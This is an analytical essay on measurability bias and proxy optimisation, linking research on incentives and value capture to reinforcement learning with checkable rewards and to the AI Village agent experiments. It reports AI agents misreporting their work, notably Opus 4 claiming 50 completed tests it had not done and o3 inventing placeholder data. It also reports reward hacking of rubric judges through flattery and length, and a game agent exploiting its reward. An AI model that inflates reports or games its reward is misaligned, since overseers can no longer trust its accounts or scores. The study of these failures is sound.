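Suppose a university wants students who will go on to do valuable work, but it can only measure their first-year grades. A formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with these grades, and an admissions officer's have a correlation of 0.4. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Suppose grades have a correlation of only 0.3 with valuable work later. If both methods predict valuable work only by predicting grades, the formula's correlation with valuable work is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the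 officer's is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The formula is still better, but both predict valuable work poorly.

But the officer might also notice curiosity, which may matter for later work without affecting first-year grades. This could raise the correlation between her judgments and valuable work to 0.2, which would make her the better guide. The formula would still come out ahead in a study that scored both methods against grades.

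Experts don't always deserve trust when the real aim is unmeasured. The officer rarely learns what became of the students she rejected, so she has little chance to find out how well she judges curiosity. If nobody has measured the aim, outcomes provide no evidence for her judgement either. It is often best to measure the aim in a few cases, even at some expense, and see which method comes closer.

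An agent told to reduce poverty faces both situations. Researchers have measured how cash transfers affect household spending, so the agent should trust their figures over its own impressions when it compares programmes. No comparable evidence links the number of emails it sends to anything that happens to poor people. Meehl's findings support relying on the cash transfer figures, but not on email counts.

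### Nguyen's value capture

Quantification fixation affects a single decision. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a more lasting change, in which a person or group takes a simplified measure from outside and adopts it as a value. His definition has three conditions:

1. An agent (here a person or a group) has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Its surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit and usually simplified version of some value.
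3. The simplified version comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that area, without the agent adapting it.

Nguyen's first example is a European holiday that one of his relatives took with two friends, who both wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily totals. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

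He also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. Afterward, most applicants simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

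Nguyen considers the applicants a clear example of value capture, but he accepts that the schools may simply have responded to incentives. A school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had reason to chase a higher place whatever they valued. Some applicants also had a practical reason, since employers look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder's reading of online discussions suggested that most cared about the rankings for their own sake. Incentives are even less likely to explain how governments responded to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments came to care deeply about their positions even though no concrete reward depended on them, and they largely ignored the long report explaining how crude the ranking was.

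People can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier may aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether it is working, and then change or drop the target. Nguyen regards this as controlled use of a proxy. In what he calls "application capture", people still describe their values as before but judge their success by the measure. An academic may say that she cares about truth but judge her papers by their citation counts.

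The restaurant experiments show a small version of the same gap. Putting the cost in numbers made people much more likely to choose the cheaper restaurant but did not make a separate group more likely to say that cost mattered most. Application capture would also be the easiest form for an evaluator to look for in an AI agent, because it doesn't require settling whether a language model has values. The evaluator can compare the agent's description of its mandate with the test it uses to declare the work finished. For example, an agent might write that it is aiming for quality and then stop because it has made ten videos.

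Nguyen objects to value capture mainly because people stop working out for themselves what they care about. An institution needs measures that it can collect easily, compare across offices and keep stable from year to year, whereas a person's values need to fit that person's life. Nguyen compares adopting an institution's measure to buying clothes off the rack. He thinks this is a real loss even when people accept the measure willingly and it motivates them.

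### Neth's reply

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks it is unclear what. By definition, a proxy leaves out part of what people value, but it may still be worth using if the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when pursuing a proxy leads to worse results.

His answer builds on a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which the true value of an outcome depends on several features, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are limited. They proved that maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. As long as a neglected feature is above its minimum, reducing it frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy.

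Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, whose true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If people can measure happiness but not beauty, and so maximise *x* alone, they end up with no beauty and a total of about 4.25.

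Whether this is a loss depends on where they began. If they had 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they had 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so chasing the proxy left them slightly better off even though it destroyed all the beauty. Neth concludes that a proxy is sure to make things worse in the end if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every possible outcome in which that feature hits its minimum is worse than today. He thinks this is often the case, because the things people fail to measure often matter a great deal.

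Neth presents this as a partial vindication of Nguyen because it explains why value capture often turns out badly. But the two accounts disagree about some cases. If a woman adopts her Fitbit's target without reflection and her life improves in every way, nothing has failed in Neth's model, but Nguyen would say she has still given up something valuable. If she invents a bad measure and pursues it to the end, the harm counts in Neth's model, but it isn't value capture because the measure didn't come from outside. Neth's question is more useful for AI agents, since a person who gives an agent a mandate mostly wants to know whether the agent's choice of measure damaged the aim.

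The model also gives a rough test of when to pursue the real aim. In the example, maximising happiness alone yields about 2.4 units less than the best outcome (6.64 − 4.25). If discovering and pursuing the true value would use up less than that, it is worth doing. Otherwise the proxy is the better choice.

The proof shows what happens when someone maximizes a proxy, but not how soon the damage begins. A proxy may work well for a while, so Neth suggests pursuing it until things start getting worse and then looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because the harm may be delayed or have another cause. An agent with a week to reduce poverty would probably finish before it had any sign that things were getting better or worse.

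## Why rewarding what can be measured starves the rest

In Neth's example, people lose all the beauty in their lives because they maximise only happiness. Most employees, by contrast, care about parts of their job that nobody measures, and their employer can decide how strongly to reward the measured parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong that reward should be.

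The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking, and more on the basic skills in the tests. Most earlier economic models treated a job as a single task, so stronger incentives produced more work, and their main drawback was exposing workers to financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, because when a job has several tasks, incentives also affect how workers divide their attention among them.

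### A worked example

Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills (*e*₁), which a test measures, and creative thinking (*e*₂), which nobody measures. The school pays her *p* for each unit of *e*₁. It pays nothing for *e*₂, but she cares about creative thinking and gets a satisfaction worth 1 from each unit. Her effort has a cost of

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + 0.5·*e*₁·*e*₂.

The last term makes the two tasks compete, since the more she does of one, the more tiring it is to add some of the other. She keeps adding effort to each task until a further unit would cost her as much as it brings. If she does some of both, this means that

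*p* = *e*₁ + 0.5·*e*₂ and 1 = *e*₂ + 0.5·*e*₁.

The second equation is equivalent to *e*₂ = 1 − 0.5·*e*₁, so each extra unit of effort on basic skills reduces effort on creative thinking by half a unit. The table shows what she does at three levels of pay and what her work is worth to the school before subtracting the cost of her effort.

| Pay (*p*) | Basic skills (*e*₁) | Creative thinking (*e*₂) | Value if creative thinking is worth three times as much | Value if both are worth the same |
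|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If creative thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the school loses a third of the value it had, but if they are worth the same, that value doubles. Test results improve by the same amount either way. The school breaks even when creative thinking is worth twice as much, because the teacher gives up half a unit of it for each unit of basic skills gained. The harm therefore depends on the worth of the unmeasured task, which can't be learned from test scores.

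The case for incentives weakens once the teacher's costs and satisfaction count too. When both tasks are worth the same, raising *p* from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the school's value. But the cost of her effort rises from 0.5 to 2, and she loses satisfaction worth 1, so the total falls from 1.5 to 0.

### When the best incentive is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best reward for a measured task shrinks as the competing task becomes more valuable, and can be zero even when the measure is perfectly accurate.

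Their starkest case is a homeowner who hires a builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing to her without them. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours. On a fixed wage, he works those hours and is happy to divide them as the owner asks. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time gives him a reason to spend all his hours on that, which makes the job worthless to her. A penalty for finishing on time would make him neglect the schedule completely. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

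This result is so extreme because the builder can move his time between tasks without any extra effort. The teacher's two tasks compete less strongly, so she gradually gives up teaching creative thinking. But if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, paying for test scores would improve both.

The two economists point to contracts that fit the model. Contracts for remodelling homes rarely reward builders for finishing on time, though delays are common, while commercial construction contracts often do. They think this is because commercial buildings are more standardised, so their quality is easier to check. They acknowledge that it could also be because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel any agreed deadline. Similarly, electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where they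 found individual sales hard to measure. These patterns are consistent with the model but don't test it directly.

An employer can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it is often best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The US Army did the opposite in its "Best of the Pack" contest, where the same platoons earned points for bodies and had villages to protect.

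### From pay to training rewards

Rewards in training have a similar role for an AI agent to pay for a worker. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a checkable reward if a program can compute it, for example by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the correct one. Researchers usually call training with such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

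Checkable rewards suit mathematics and programming, but they cover only part of what people want from agents. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that puts a project's completion rate at 92 percent when the source data show 78 percent. A program that only checks whether the report exists will pass it.

Training an AI model differs from paying a teacher a bonus in two ways. A teacher can return to her old habits when the bonus ends, but training changes the model itself, so the effects may continue when nobody is scoring its work. A teacher also has limited hours to divide between tasks, while a model that improves at mathematics need not get worse at giving advice. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the harm arises because tasks compete, and only experiments can show whether an AI model's skills compete too.

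If training favours countable work, it could affect an agent in two ways. It could make the agent better at such work, which would raise *v*, the value of an hour spent on it. An agent that then chose countable subgoals might be using its abilities sensibly. Or training could raise *b*, so that the agent preferred countable subgoals even when it could do more good elsewhere, and only this effect would be measurability bias.

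### Christiano's argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential version of the argument about ability in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would increase people's power to get what they can measure much faster than their power to get what they can't.

In his example of an election, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. They can also build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that would win his vote. These methods work for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. But someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice can't use trial and error, because the answer depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. They need to understand what makes their advice good.

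Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than others, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap because it can test far more strategies than people can. He listed pairs of goals that he thought would diverge, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or improving people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. He thought people could notice the problems and improve their measures for a while, but that the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning. Corrections would then also depend on trial and error aimed at something measurable.

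The start of this argument has held up fairly well. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress on tasks with checkable answers, but open-ended writing has no comparable check, and models trained without one tend to write fluent, low-quality text. The later steps are more speculative. Better AI systems might also help people evaluate things that are now hard to measure, for instance by showing them which of someone's claims are false, and this would narrow the gap with tasks that are easy to check.

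Christiano was writing about the direction of whole societies. His argument gives a reason to expect agents to be better at measurable work, but it doesn't imply that a particular agent will choose a measurable subgoal when a better one is available.

### Effects on open-ended tasks

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how training on checkable rewards affects open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the prompts and the reward. Some copies earned a checkable reward for correct answers to maths problems. Others were scored by a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

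The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The maths column shows the percentage of problems solved. The other two columns show the percentage of comparisons in which a judging model picked the trained model's answer over another model's, on two standard sets of open-ended requests.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
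| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, checkable reward | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths made the model much better at conversation, so these skills were more like tasks that help each other than like the teacher's two tasks. Its conversation still fell short of that of the model trained on chat, which improved about twice as much on AlpacaEval and did almost as well at maths. More checkable questions didn't close the gap either, as another model trained on 46 times as many prompts from a wider range of subjects scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

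The reward was only part of the reason. When Yin and colleagues kept the maths prompts but replaced the checkable reward with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by just 4.4 points. It rose much more when they also changed the prompts, probably because one correct answer to a maths problem can't be much better than another. The experiments used small models and single replies, with a language model judging the conversations, so they don't show how an agent would behave over days of work.

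Neglect can also occur within a single task. *RLPF* (2026), a study of training models to write fast code, compared a reward for correct programs with one that also took speed into account. When only correctness was rewarded, 36.6 percent of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0 percent when speed also counted. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Speed was also easy to add to the reward because a computer can time a program. Adding a reward for whether a charity gave better advice is much harder.

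### Habits that training leaves behind

A reward for correct answers usually gives a model nothing for declining to answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared how often models declined to answer factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had more reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted, answering 34.6 percent correctly compared with 27.5 percent for V3.

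The change was less beneficial in a family of Qwen models. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63, but both got about 17 percent right on the questions they shared. A third version, trained on examples of reasoning without reinforcement learning, left 76 unanswered, so checkable rewards are not the only way to produce this behavior. Tu and colleagues say that such side effects are neither inevitable with checkable rewards nor unique to them.

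A habit learned in training can override a direct request. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, rewarded a model for solving maths problems and putting each answer in a box. They then asked it to write the answer after four hash signs instead. Before training, the model had followed this request 95 percent of the time. In four of five training runs, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and the model nearly always used the box when it failed to comply. In the fifth run, compliance rose slightly.

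The box was there only so that a program could find the answer. If an agent's habits work the same way, it might keep producing things a program can check, even after someone has asked for quality. But a preference for a format is much simpler than a preference for a kind of goal, and the fifth run shows that even this simple habit doesn't always form.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes another side effect, found by Cheng and colleagues. To make a model less inclined to agree with users, they rewarded it for correctly judging whether statements were true. The share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5 to 51.5 percent. The model seems to have learned to be more suspicious in general.

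An older experiment, discussed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), comes closer to the choice of a subgoal. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key, and collecting the key ended the level. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder because success usually followed. The agent could earn that credit repeatedly, so it stayed on the top rung and never went for the key. A language model that keeps sending emails for a charity may look similar, but the game agent was maximising a reward it was still receiving, and the language model receives no such reward.

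No published study appears to have tested directly whether training on checkable rewards makes agents prefer countable subgoals. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with checkable rewards and the other with ratings of overall quality. They could then give both copies a vague mandate and compare the subgoals they chose. The copies would need to be equally good at the work, since otherwise a difference in choices might reflect ability.

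Without such a test, other explanations are just as plausible. Language models learn from text written by people, who tend to favour options described in numbers and often report their work in counts. An agent could pick up measurability bias from that text before any reinforcement learning.

### Rubrics as a remedy

If checkable rewards leave out too much, developers can try to make more of the work checkable with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. For instance, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the likely illness, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning side effects. An answer that met only the first and last criteria would earn 7 out of 10.

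This resembles the mechanical method that Meehl favoured, in which someone rates qualities that are hard to measure and a formula combines the ratings. Some evidence suggests that it helps. *CM2* (2026), which uses checklists to train agents that work with tools, cites studies in which detailed criteria worked substantially better than a single overall score. *Reward Engine* also requires the judge to support its decisions with evidence. For the weekly report, the judge would have to recalculate the completion rate from the source data, and would find the error. However, the researchers did not test this system as a reward for reinforcement learning.

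Training on a rubric can also make answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions. They used one language model as the judge during training and checked its decisions against a panel of three stronger ones. With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. Early in the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65 percent. Often the judge had given credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

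A stronger judge reduced these errors to between 15 and 21 percent in medicine but did not solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the medical prompts when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

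The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on correctness or on leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can be misleading or tedious, so even a rubric meant to capture quality can favour what is easiest to specify. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline. They also ran each training setup only once, so they could not tell how much results vary between runs, and they relied on language models to assess overall quality.

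Adding more criteria could help, especially ones that penalise errors and padding, but models can also exploit the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length as ways they do this.

Another option is to stop training before the damage outweighs the benefit, much as Neth recommends for proxies in general. In the medical training with the weak judge, the model's score on a separate health test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes watching for such a gap by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers every 20 steps. This works only if the stronger judge can recognise good work, so it is less useful for aims that nobody knows how to assess.

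Giving a rubric to an agent with a vague mandate would only replace the counts it chose for itself with counts chosen by someone else. For example, the staff of the AI Village might have asked for videos with a clear title, good sound and a finished script. An agent could have made ten videos in a day that met all three criteria, and none that anyone wanted to watch.

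## Videos and documents: agents that counted their output

The AI Village's YouTube goal ran from 18 to 22 May 2026. An agent that published its maximum of ten videos on the first day may have been aiming for the number, or it may have kept going because videos were easy to make. The same two explanations are possible for agents that spent weeks on documents and spreadsheets when the staff had asked for something else.

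### Five days on YouTube

The staff put four agents in a chat room called #best and the rest in one called #rest. The agents could choose any topic, as long as they made the videos for humans and spent no time promoting them. The opening message also told them to find ways of making the videos better if they ran out of work.

According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.5 published ten philosophical videos on the first day, GPT-5.4 published ten about fixing websites, and Claude Opus 4.6 published ten visual essays. The agents had about 20 hours for the whole goal, at four hours a day, or roughly 24 minutes for each video. All three were in #rest, where agents shared settings for FFmpeg, a video-assembly program, and congratulated each other on how many videos they had published. Opus 4.5 was probably the agent that announced "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED", since the announcement includes the title of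 a video on its channel.

The next day the staff told the agents that most of them had uploaded a lot of low-quality videos, and that this was "the opposite of what this week's goal was about". They limited the agents to one upload a day and asked them to try subjects other than AI research. One agent looked back at its ten videos, called them illustrated blog posts, and wrote, "I prioritized reaching the maximum count over creating genuinely excellent content."

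This sounds like measurability bias, but the agent wrote it after the staff had complained about quantity, and it may have adopted their explanation. The "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED" announcement is better evidence because nobody had criticised the count yet. The totals are weaker evidence, because an agent that made videos as fast as it could, with no target, would also have stopped at ten, the most the message allowed. Once an agent has a program that turns text into a video, the next video needs little more than new text. At least one agent seems to have treated ten as a goal, but easy production may be enough to explain the others' totals.

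After the rebuke, agents began to review each other's work, especially in #best. Claude Opus 4.7 went through videos scene by scene. Reviewers, including Opus 4.7, found overlapping labels, silence at the end of a video and stray code on closing screens. An agent can find faults like these without knowing whether anyone would enjoy the video, but some comments also addressed how well a video worked. One reviewer picked out the slide that made another agent's argument clear and explained why it was effective. The AI-written summary concludes that the videos improved, although nobody seems to have compared the early ones with the later ones.

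It is also unclear how well the correction lasted. According to the summary, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which joined on the third day, made ten videos in two days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than forty by the end of the week. Both figures exceed the limit of one upload a day, and forty is four times the staff's limit for a whole channel. Either the staff did not enforce their limits or the summary is wrong, perhaps because it includes unpublished videos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the summary, so it was describing its own model's work.

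GPT-5.5, which was in #best, published nothing all week and said it had not finished listening to the audio or checking the captions. This shows that an agent with the same instructions need not pursue the maximum, but GPT-5.5 also missed the minimum of one video. The summary names no agent in #best that published ten on the first day. If the staff put the strongest models there, as the name suggests, those models may have had better judgement. Being in a different room from the agents celebrating their totals may also have helped.

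Opus 4.5 had more success with "The Art of Noticing", a video with a hidden red balloon and a 40-second exercise for the viewer. It drew only 76 views, but also some engagement from fans. Views are also a count, but an agent can't increase them just by uploading again. It is unclear whether Opus 4.5 made this video before or after the rebuke.

DeepSeek-V3.2 worked only with text and had no browser, so it could not upload the three videos it made. It wrote production guides instead, one of them 202 lines long. Later in the week it announced a system of templates that supposedly cut planning time by 48 percent, and a 12-week mentorship programme, although the goal lasted only one week. When the Village's software warned it for idling, it wrote reports explaining that it was not idle. DeepSeek does not seem to have been trying to raise the 48 percent figure, although it looks like a measurement.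 It mostly produced documents because it could work only with text.

### Planning a benchmark instead of running it

Documents had also dominated the agents' work on an earlier Village goal. In July 2025 the staff asked the agents to design a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for how well AI agents pursue open-ended goals, and to test themselves on it. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes what followed in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

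The agents began by writing. Three of them, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately produced nearly identical frameworks with the same name. The agents then added task descriptions, scoring rubrics and categories. According to the summary, this went on for two weeks, though its day numbering shows that a staff member called Adam stepped in after ten days. He told the agents that they had "almost entirely spent time writing and editing Google Docs" and that he would love to see them doing things.

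A count does not seem to have driven the agents' work in this first stage. A benchmark needs some documents, and writing was easier for these agents than most other work on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept clicking in the wrong place and reporting the results as bugs in Google's software. The agents could also improve a document every day, but they had to run their tests to learn whether the tests were any good.

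After Adam's message, Opus 4 started building small web programs, about one every 25 minutes. It had reported 30 completed tests by the end of that week and 50 by the following Thursday. At that speed, 50 tests would take about 21 hours. The Village ran for about three hours each weekday, or 27 hours over this period, so the total was not obviously impossible.

It was false, however. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky, a member of the Village's staff, writes that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 tests "when it had done only a fraction". The AI-written summary still presents the 50 tests as an achievement. The language model that wrote it had the agents' reports to work from, and apparently a confident total can mislead another model as easily as a human reader.

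The ten YouTube videos existed, but Opus 4 could raise its total of tests just by declaring another one complete, so the total was poor evidence of what it had done. It is hard to tell whether Opus 4 was trying to reach a high number or only exaggerated when it reported its work. Tekofsky says that Claude agents often overstated their achievements. She also describes a search of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Other false claims came with no such sign, so Opus 4 may have inflated its total without planning to look productive.

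People who evaluate agents also rely on counts of output. Tekofsky shows that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by noting that it finished 15 chess matches and 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while the older model finished 8 of each. These counts are reasonable evidence of pace, which is how she uses them, but they would be poor evidence of quality, since an agent that made ten bad videos in a day would also score highly.

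### The spreadsheets of o3 and GPT-5

While Opus 4 was reporting tests, o3 was trying to restore a row that had disappeared from the spreadsheet recording them. On the thirteenth day of the goal, o3 began searching the spreadsheet's old versions for a copy. It dragged scrollbars that kept jumping back and accidentally opened the calculator dozens of times. After one session, it wrote that it had changed no data and described the work as "pure navigation progress". It was still searching when the goal ended almost two weeks later.

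This was part of a wider habit. Tekofsky writes that o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for neglecting their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end". When o3 couldn't find real data, it would fill the gap with plausible placeholders and later forget that it had made them up, so a full spreadsheet could contain very little information.

A plan for a scavenger hunt shows how such work can grow. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's account of the Village as an outside observer, describes how the staff gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of local infrastructure and events across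 24 time zones. Meanwhile, o3 began a flowchart and proposed a data dashboard, although nobody had collected any data for it.

Kozobarich points out that each step made sense on its own. A scavenger hunt needs locations, a list of locations may need extra data about each one, and all that data may need a dashboard. The plan became unworkable because the agents kept adding to it and never asked whether the whole plan was still worth doing. They were not aiming for a particular number of features.

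The spreadsheets are more ambiguous. Each filled cell is visible progress, so measurability bias could have drawn o3 and GPT-5 to them. But neither Tekofsky nor Kozobarich reports that these agents set themselves a target number of rows or sheets. OpenAI's models may instead have had a strong habit of organising information. The Village's memory system could have reinforced that habit, because each agent starts a session by reading notes from earlier ones. If o3 had noted that a spreadsheet needed fixing, it would probably go back to it. Tekofsky warns that, in the Village, a model's tendencies can't be separated from the effects of one agent's accumulated notes.

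Newer models may have less of this habit. Tekofsky says that GPT-5.2 had not shown it, but her review ends in December 2025, the month OpenAI released that model. DeepSeek's templates and mentorship programme came five months later, so the broader tendency to build systems instead of doing the work had not disappeared from the Village.

To explain why agents keep going, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "the path of least resistance is to keep posting" because it had tools and time left and its architecture rewarded activity. This self-report is weak evidence about the cause, but it describes the behaviour in several of these cases better than a preference for numbers does.

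Kozobarich's broader account is that agents lack a reliable signal that they have achieved an open-ended goal, so they invent one. Lacking a reliable signal can also make them stop too early. After a run of short sessions with technical problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. An agent that stops early and one that makes its tenth video may both have trouble telling how good their work is. The account doesn't explain why an agent picks one signal over another, which may still depend partly on whether a count is available.

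### Hall's constitution experiment

Andy Hall, a political scientist, found a similar expansion outside the Village. He gave a group of Claude-powered agents a fixed pool of tokens, a kind of play money, to allocate in each session. The agents had different goals and personalities, and together they demanded more than the pool contained, so they had to compromise. They could propose policies, debate, amend and vote, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went.

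Hall describes the result in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, longer than the US Constitution with all its amendments. The agents were spending nearly all their time in full session on procedural amendments. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he writes that they "drowned in process" and got almost nothing of substance done.

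Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were counting words. Hall had encouraged them to write a constitution, and they could always propose another amendment. Amendments may also have been easier to agree on than spending, because a decision about tokens leaves some agents with less than they wanted, while a new rule about how to table a proposal takes nothing from anyone straight away. Giving the agents a constitution they could not amend would show how much of the problem came from inviting them to write one.

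The agents worried that the rules contained weaknesses they could no longer keep track of. Kozobarich quotes one agent's warning about "becoming bogged down in process at the expense of action". They kept adding rules even though they had described the problem correctly.

Hall later ran a simpler legislature with thirty Stanford students. Each student trained an agent to represent them, gave it 100 tokens and watched it vote on three proposals like those put to company shareholders. The agents could make public statements and offer each other tokens for votes. Every agent could see its balance and could have tried to raise it or at least spend it carefully, but many paid agents that were already voting the way they wanted. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and finished with the most tokens in the class, though according to the article this may have been a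 fluke.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* concludes that the agents "did not actually care" about their balances, because the tokens were not connected to anything real. Another possibility is that they didn't understand whose votes mattered. Either way, most of these agents did not pursue a number just because they could see it. They had more reason to pursue the number of YouTube videos than the token balance, because an agent could raise the number of videos alone and the staff's message had mentioned it.

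Some experimental evidence suggests that encouraging output can harm other parts of a task. In TerraLingua, a study Kozobarich discusses, researchers put agents in a simulated world where they could leave written artifacts for others to find. In one version, they encouraged the agents to be more creative and make new artifacts. The agents produced more for a while, but their society became less stable because they put less effort into navigating and gathering resources. This resembles the teacher who gives up creative thinking to raise test scores, except that the researchers asked for novelty and did not reward a higher total.

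### Whether longer reports score better

Agents might also write too much because the people or models grading them reward length. If so, training on those grades would encourage long answers even in an agent that never counts its words. The best place to check is research on "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports.

These reports vary widely in length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 200 reports that four agents wrote in answer to 50 research questions. They run from about 2,000 to 158,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a median of about 9,600. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Gemini's reports average about 7,500 words, ChatGPT's about 6,300 and Perplexity's about 1,800.

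*ResearchRubrics* also compares length with scores and finds that longer reports from Gemini and ChatGPT tended to score higher. *Caesar* (2026), which introduces an agent for exploring the web, and *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, contain similar comparisons.

| Study | Outputs compared | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | Reports by Gemini and ChatGPT | About 0.20 to 0.28 |
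| *Caesar* | Answers by all agents | 0.47 |
| *Caesar* | Answers by deep research agents only | −0.13 |
| *DEER* | 800 reports | Close to 0 |

The two figures from *Caesar* show how such a correlation can mislead. Deep research agents wrote longer and better answers than simpler agents, so length and quality rose together across all the agents. Among the deep research agents alone, longer answers scored slightly worse. *Caesar* had a reason to look for this result, since it aimed to show that its own agent had not won through length, but *DEER* supports the finding with a larger sample. *DEER* also checked each of its 50 tasks separately, in case some favoured long reports and others short ones, and found little association between length and quality in most.

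The correlations in *ResearchRubrics* are fairly weak too. Length would account for only about 4 to 8 percent of the variation in scores, and the researchers think longer reports did better partly because they covered more of the rubric's criteria. Broader coverage may help the reader, but rewarding it also gives an agent a reason to include everything that might earn credit, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training experiment, where answers became more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

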